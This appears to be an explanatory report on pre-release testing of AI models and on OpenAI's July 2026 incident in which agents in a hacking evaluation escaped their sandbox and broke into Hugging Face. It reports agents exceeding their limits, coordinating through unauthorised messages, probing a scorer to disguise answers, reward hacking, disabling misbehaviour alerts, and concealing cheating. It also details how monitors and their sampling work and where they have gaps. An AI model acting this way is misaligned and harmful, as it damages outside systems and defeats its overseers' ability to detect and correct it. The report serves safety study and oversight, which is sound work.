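Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems made to produce non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban also covers systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The ban could therefore apply to a general-purpose product like standalone Grok, but regulators and courts still have to decide which measures are reasonable.

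## Deployment simulation and automated auditing: testing models before release

Some of the faults described so far, such as the sycophancy in OpenAI's update, reached users because no pre-release test covered them. Developers tend to write a test after seeing a failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that when the company identifies a way a model goes wrong, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around that fault and runs them on later models. Its tests for GPT-6.2, for example, check whether an agent gets around an explicit denial of permission or hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing its work.

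Fixed tests can show that a known fault has returned, but they are poor at finding new ones. When OpenAI's staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company then built new tests from those failures.

Fixed tests are also a poor way to estimate how often a fault will occur. Test writers choose prompts likely to provoke the fault, so a model that fails on 5% of them might fail in one ordinary conversation in a thousand, or one in a million.

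### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured this evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. The researchers gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested and, separately, for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how overseers might check or score the work. The simulated conversations in the table are real ones with a new final answer from the model.

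| Format | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
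| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column mostly reflects the form of the tests. The copy that judged the transcripts relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, so a score near 100% doesn't mean the model was thinking about being tested while it worked. The other two columns are better evidence of whether it was, though they miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

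Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that metagamed a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that the model's guess about the purpose of a test helps explain the gap. A model might mistake a warning for a puzzle it is supposed to get past. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

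Evaluation awareness is becoming a bigger problem as models improve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra did.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a five-step method that avoids most of the clues because its prompts come from real users.

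1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and software removes identifying details.
2. OpenAI cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. An automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
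4. Grading models count how often each listed kind occurs. That rate is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of a tool. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised the forecasts afterwards, once they had made the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

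| Kind of content | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Across the releases studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The simulation did best at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them, compared with seven for an older OpenAI test made of prompts that earlier models had failed. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where it could not detect a change because no model had failed any of its prompts.

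Nine of those 13 cases come from releases that OpenAI analysed in hindsight. In the four that involve GPT-5.4, the simulation was right every time and the older test was right twice. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

The simulation's forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. They were about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Where the rate changed a lot, the simulation was closer in eight of 11 cases. Those cases matter most for a decision about release, but a developer can't know beforehand which ones they will be.

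The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and OpenAI's real servers. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real environment. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, a difference in the software that generated the answers.

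Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the automated auditor works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the auditor found it when the researchers later simulated that release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the auditor has been shown to catch only one such fault, which was fairly common.

A forecast can closely match the outcome even when the graders are wrong, because the same graders score both. If they always missed a certain kind of lie, the two rates could match perfectly and both be too low.

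### Agents, new uses and outside researchers

Simulation is harder for agents, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's agents demonstrated this danger in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. It gives that model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's staff by showing a judge model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, while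 random guessing would give 50%.

Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once a more capable model exists. The simulation covers a single answer, so it doesn't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over a long conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, they still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to decide whether a particular model is fit for release.

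### How large a sample has to be

A simulation can reveal a failure only if the failure appears in the sample. By the formula used earlier for tests of Grok's system prompt, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of about 300,000.

Three cases may not be enough for anyone to notice a new pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their auditor would reliably recognise a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten such faults. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to find faults that occur at least once in 35,000. By the same standard, finding a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would take about 2 million conversations.

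Known faults are easier to count, but OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If a service handled a billion conversations a day, that failure would happen about 100 times daily. Very rare and very harmful faults still require red-teaming and targeted tests.

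### Finding failures through users' reactions

OpenAI also looks for unknown failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which a reasoning model reads past conversations, again only from users who allow this, and picks out those in which the user becomes more upset or frustrated. The model then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change, quotes the evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7. Another step groups similar cases so that researchers can see patterns.

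Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT used outdated sources, described a different earthquake and kept insisting on its answer. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and deliver results later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and got one that deleted all their data.

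Nobody had told the system to look for these particular faults. As a check, Sheahan used it to compare models and found differences that OpenAI already knew about, including that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer false statements.

The method finds a failure only after someone has suffered it, so it helps the next release more than the current one. It also depends on users being unhappy. The sycophantic GPT-4o pleased many of the people it misled, so a search for worsening moods could easily have missed them. Some catches are lucky, such as a probable romance scam that the system flagged because the scammer's own messages pleading for a gift card sounded distressed.

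### Petri: one model tests another

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, creates new situations, whereas simulation replays ones that have already occurred. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then plays the user and the environment, including the results of any tools, and the target model responds as it would in use. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.

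In one scenario, the auditor plays a hospital administrator who asks the target to review a patient's case. The files include a memo showing that managers shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The target can switch off the monitoring, and the researcher wants to know whether it will. If one approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another.

Petri runs on Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that is now widely used for evaluations. Inspect can run the same test on most companies' models, so researchers don't have to write new code for each model.

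Anthropic ran the 111 scenarios in Petri's first release on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. It also suspects that Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made some of its results look slightly too good.

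Some models acting as agents inside fictional companies also tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. A few did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were partly responding to narrative patterns. A test that reads like fiction may therefore measure how a model continues a story as well as how it would behave in deployment.

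### Making the audits realistic

Much of the later work on Petri has gone into realism. The original auditor had recognisable habits, such as using the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. Together with edits to the older scenarios, this reduced expressed evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But some models also took less unprompted action, apparently because the temptations had become too subtle for them to detect.

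In May 2026, version 3.0 of Petri separated the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently. It also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth. An add-on called Dish tests a coding agent inside the software that customers use. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, Dish works with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and gives the agent its real instructions and tools.

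More realistic material has had mixed results. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of audits that passed for real sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. Either artificial settings had not distorted this behaviour much, or the audits were still too easy to recognise for the difference to show. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a tool for writing convincing single messages did not make whole audits more convincing.

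Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute relies on it heavily to test whether models would sabotage AI research. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would trust that its results were independent of any AI company. The handover matters because Anthropic had been using a tool it controlled to publish comparisons of its own models with competitors'.

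### When the grader is wrong

All these methods depend on models that grade other models, because the volume is too large for people.

A judge model can give the same transcript different scores on different runs. When Anthropic had the same judge score a Petri transcript twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges also differ from one another. GPT-5 rated some OpenAI models as better behaved than other judges did, and o4-mini was so lenient that Anthropic advises against using it alone. In the first release, Anthropic averaged the scores of five judges, which reduces the effect of one judge's bias but not of a mistake they all share.

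Sheahan compared graders with human experts on a set of conversations that contained more problems than ordinary traffic. GPT-5's severity ratings were closest to the experts', followed by those of the older o3 and then o1. GPT-5 was also best at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Sheahan concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for this work. A grader's measured precision is higher on a set with so many problems than it would be on ordinary traffic.

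False alarms can be the larger problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a 2026 study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs. The article also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. That precision might be acceptable for a team that reads every flagged case, but it would badly distort an estimate of how often a model cheats.

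Training can make an auditor more likely to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for producing transcripts that a judge found concerning, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target and by including targets with no hidden problems. Trained this way, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on their overall measure. Rosu and Wang also note that existing automated auditors largely fail against models deliberately trained to resist them.

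### What the tests cost

Fixed tests take skilled people a long time to write and are expensive to run on agents. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluating several agents on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars in model use. Deployment simulation requires a large initial investment in software. After that, a developer can reuse the graders and pays mostly for computing power, so it can look for rarer faults by buying more computing power.

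Petri mainly saves researchers' time. Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. The computing adds up, though. The first comparison of 14 models produced 7,770 transcripts and 38,850 sets of scores. Long agent transcripts cost far more to read. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

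By December 2026, OpenAI was combining fixed tests, observation of real use and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. The agents can find weaknesses that ordinary use rarely exposes. But their success depends on their methods, access and resources, and doesn't show how often a fault will occur, according to *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, РБК-Україна's summary of OpenAI's post.

Outsiders are starting to check the quality of these tests. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November, the research organisation Transluce said its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

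## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a pre-release test of how well its models could hack. During the test, the AI agents left their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

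OpenAI had received several warnings in the preceding weeks. It published them on 26 August in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and acknowledged that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response.

### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

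The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 17,613 actions by adding up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report. The agents also misused an account at another online service and a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

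The agents seem to have been careful with destructive commands. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that whenever an agent sent one to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. He concluded that the agent was mapping what it could do and was not trying to break things.

OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking. Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible, the agents had a long time to work on them, and they went looking for the solutions elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request and reached a somewhat different conclusion. They found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. The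 reviewers counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged unauthorised messages, about 700 of which took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

If the agents were only trying to get answers, removing impossible tasks and hiding the solutions would remove much of the incentive for this behavior. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, they might do the same in any automatically scored test.

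### Three warnings before the breach

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent taking part in unauthorised messaging, and cases of disallowed internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the messaging or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
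| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | Staff opened an incident, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |

OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Within a day, agents had reached the internet again. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and stayed until 13 July, and OpenAI did not find out for another week.

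### Why nobody connected the warnings

By 5 July, people at OpenAI collectively knew that agents were getting online without permission, messaging one another and taking over internal systems, but different groups knew different parts of this. OpenAI has not publicly explained why the staff who knew about the messages did not tell the leaders who ran incident response.

The test setting probably made the signs easier to dismiss. When a company's security staff trace suspicious traffic to an authorised penetration test, they can usually close the case. On 27 June, the responders traced the traffic to a test in which agents were supposed to hack. That explained why the agents were hacking, but not why they were attacking systems outside the test.

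The response on 5 July was more thorough, but staff treated the problem as a software fault. They closed the known vulnerability, reported it to the software's developer and restarted the evaluations. This removed the route the agents had used, but the agents were still ready to look for another.

That readiness had developed during training. The research model had trained while unauthorised messaging and internet access were possible. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, training had in some cases rewarded models for using unintended methods when their proper tools failed. Stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the July intrusion only if someone had also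 looked into why the agents behaved this way.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue. CyberScoop reports that by late August the company had concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, as Dubach notes, about two days after they entered its production systems. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face went to the police before it knew where the attack had come from. On 16 July it told the public that it had suffered an unusually automated attack.

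Hugging Face's investigators had to reconstruct thousands of actions, which would have been slow without AI. Commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own systems. The model reviewed more than 17,000 actions and helped contain the breach.

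Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, it also did not have to send evidence full of its own credentials to another company, and no other company could refuse its requests or suspend its account during an emergency. The same properties make open models attractive to criminals.

Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company, which then relied on a Chinese model for its defence. Verified-access programmes could give defenders another option, but a company that first applies during an intrusion may get approval too late. A security team would need to arrange access in advance and check that the model will read malicious code.

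### How the two companies made the link

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. It had records of agents that had broken out of a test but did not yet know that they had attacked anyone outside the company. Hugging Face, which had evidence of an intrusion, still had not identified the attacker.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but it led OpenAI to discover the attack.

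The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. From the combined evidence, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

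OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it began to suspect its own agents, and told the public a day later. The delay came earlier, when neither company knew what evidence the other had. If they had compared technical evidence on 17 July, they might have connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents before the agents went deeper into OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI would have needed a reason to offer its records, and the staff who might have recognized such a reason were not all talking to each other.

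### Containment and the pause in training

OpenAI first stopped the test, then the agents' access, and finally the model itself.

| Date | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| 19–20 July | Stopped the running ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones |
| 20 July | Removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created; cut research workloads off from outside networks |
| From 20 July | Began rebuilding the compromised systems |
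| 23 July | Reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and locked away the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down |

The discovery of 29 July shows why a company needs an inventory of its models before an emergency. Developers save many versions of a model during training and may copy them to several places, so an order to shut down a model works only if someone knows where every version is running. OpenAI kept the affected versions in restricted storage and removed the other copies it could find. Researchers can study the stored versions to learn what went wrong, but someone has to guard them.

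The company also slowed development of other models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale. Many other research tasks also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

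The breach was one of two reasons for the pause. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, might reach "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the company's rules. It is therefore hard to tell how long OpenAI would have paused for the breach alone.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign because the company had tied it to meeting a safety standard rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify.

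OpenAI also moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work in August, according to a source quoted by Reuters and cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The article also reports that in earlier years employees had raised other security concerns, such as overly broad access to internal documents, with executives and the board.

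Pausing is easier to justify inside a company if competitors do it too. InfoCom reports that by December, OpenAI was citing a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as an argument for common safety standards. The company said it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable rules.

### The safeguards missing from the test

Customers who use OpenAI's models get them with several protections that the agents in the test did not have.

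The first is a set of classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI had turned these off on purpose, because the test could not measure how well a model hacks if its attempts were blocked. The company later found that the classifiers would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. This is limited evidence, because classifiers that flag hacking would also have flagged much of the work the test had asked for, and could not by themselves have distinguished an assigned attack from an unauthorised one.

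The second is the system prompt and surrounding software in products such as Codex, which instruct a model to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models attack systems outside the task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the customer version of the instructions and software could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. If the same reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part. The real number might have been lower, since many agents joined after others had made progress. But a few persistent agents may be enough, because one agent's discovery helped hundreds of others in July.

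Codex can also use auto-review, in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen and either blocks them or asks the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on recorded sessions from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

The fourth missing safeguard was monitoring for misalignment, which checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs such as deception or unauthorised access. OpenAI had such monitors but had concentrated them on its employees' coding agents and was not running them in this evaluation. Anthropic had a similar gap when its bioweapon classifiers did not cover contractors' traffic.

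OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers, but it is less clear why the test needed to run without monitoring. A monitor that only alerts staff does not stop a model from showing what it can do, and a test that removes other restrictions from a model skilled at hacking needs more supervision than ordinary use. The agents' security environment did include intrusion detection tools, which raised the alerts of June and July. But those tools could detect only what the agents did to the network, while a misalignment monitor could also have read what the agents were planning.

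### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since built a larger monitoring system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Activation probes first check the model's internal activity, then a reviewer model reads the suspicious cases. An investigating agent can also go through the full history. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before an engineer is alerted.

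Like the first stage of OpenAI's biology monitor, the probes favour recall over precision. OpenAI is still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, as Diario TI reports. If an agent's misbehaviour were spread over *n* separate pieces of traffic and the probes missed all of them, the chance that at least one would still reach the reviewer is

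1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which passes 90% at 45 pieces. A single brief violation would have only a one-in-20 chance. The reviewer would also have to recognise the problem when it saw it.

OpenAI estimated in August that the whole system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, though the share varied widely between tasks. By late October, the system covered all internal use of Codex and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

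OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors switched on to test whether they would have helped. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

OpenAI knew what the agents had done when it built the system, and it had deliberately improved its ability to recognise that kind of behaviour. The system may therefore miss future incidents even if it catches this one in a replay. Diario TI notes that the reconstruction is the company's own and that nobody has published an independent check.

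The replay also measures only detection, not the response to an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Thirty hours' notice is plenty of time to stop an evaluation, but the person who receives the alert still has to decide to stop it.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system meant to flag misbehaviour and turned off some of its alerts. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Outside testers have also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

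### New rules for responders

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan when the breach happened. In August it said it was adding a procedure for misaligned models, because their behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

| Question | In June and July 2026 | Under the revised plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which signs must staff escalate? | On-call staff judged the June alert themselves | Severity triggers cover behaviour such as trying to leave a sandbox or coordinating with other agents without permission |
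| Who decides? | Leaders lacked information that other staff had | The plan names the teams involved and who may pause work, isolate systems, arrange notices to outsiders and approve a restart |
| When does the activity stop? | The June test went on because staff saw no need to stop it | Responders should pause it unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-severity alert is false |
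| How do they stop it? | On 19 July, responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the test | Tools to halt a whole class of tests at once, still in development in August |

The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. In June, someone needed a reason to interrupt the test. Under the new rule, responders need a reason to let it continue. This makes sense when a missed escape would cost far more than an unnecessary pause. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss from ignoring a real one and *C* the cost of pausing, then a pause is worthwhile whenever

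*p* × *L* > *C*.

If a pause wastes $200,000 of computing time and an escape would cause $20 million of damage, responders should pause unless they are at least 99% sure the alert is false. An engineer woken at night can rarely be that sure within half an hour.

The rule will be disruptive if false alarms often reach the highest severity, and people who keep losing work to them will be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly. OpenAI pages the research team along with the safety and security teams, so some of the people judging an alert may want their experiment to go on. The requirement to be conclusive gives the others grounds to insist on a pause. OpenAI was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

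The authority to approve a restart may be as important as the authority to pause. In July, OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. A person named to approve the restart would at least have had to ask whether the agents were likely to try again.

When OpenAI described the plan, it was still developing the severity triggers and had not yet specified all the teams. The company has published less about these rules than about its monitors, so outsiders cannot easily judge how they would apply to an ambiguous case such as the alert of 27 June.

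### An escape in September

In September, soon after the new arrangements began, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models again while it strengthened containment.

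This is better evidence than the replay, because the staff did not know the event was coming. The escape reached human review in 18 minutes, compared with more than a week in July. OpenAI's decision to pause training more widely also suggests that it was now considering problems beyond the single security hole.

However, in the September case a model still got out, two months after OpenAI had begun rebuilding its research systems. Monitoring limits the damage from a broken sandbox only if the company can respond before the damage is done. OpenAI caught this escape quickly, but a faster or more destructive agent could do a lot in 18 minutes.

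### Public reports of misaligned models

On 16 September, OpenAI began publishing reports on individual cases of unexpected model behaviour. Under the process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether it warrants disclosure.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three reporting tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no deadline for complex cases, which may involve harm to other companies. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

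The first six reports cover less serious events. In October 2025, a model that could not find the information it needed for a test uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it as a source. In April 2026, a group of agents that were supposed to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent put them on the public internet and sent the others a link. In another report, an unreleased model produced instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating.

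Reports like these are useful even when nobody has come to harm. In the uploads of 2025 and April 2026, as in the events of that summer, a model that could not finish its task in the permitted way went outside its limits. Other developers who read the reports could look for the same pattern in their own agents. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs and are not a complete list of known cases.

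OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and that company officials knew but decided not to disclose it. OpenAI answered that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. The new framework should mean fewer cases fall between its categories, but it gives outsiders no way to check what OpenAI has left out.

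OpenAI presents the framework as a first step towards an industry standard. It has also said it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Other developers have also had incidents to report, including Anthropic and Meta, whose models broke into real systems during tests. The framework is voluntary and does not determine whether the law required a report on the Hugging Face breach.

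### What the August report left out

In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency". He wanted complete records of the agents' actions, so that other researchers could study them, and $100 million worth of computing power for work on defences. Some security researchers thought he was overstating how new the attack was and blamed a badly configured test environment. Bad configuration explains how the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack nobody had asked for.

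OpenAI's 37-page report gave a detailed timeline but fell well short of what Delangue had requested. Forlini points out that it did not include the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, which would help readers judge whether the instructions had encouraged them to go too far. It also contained no code and left out the messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. It did quote one agent's short request for a missing file and gave an invented example of another message. Hugging Face's post-mortem, published four weeks earlier, was shorter but included code and evidence from its systems.

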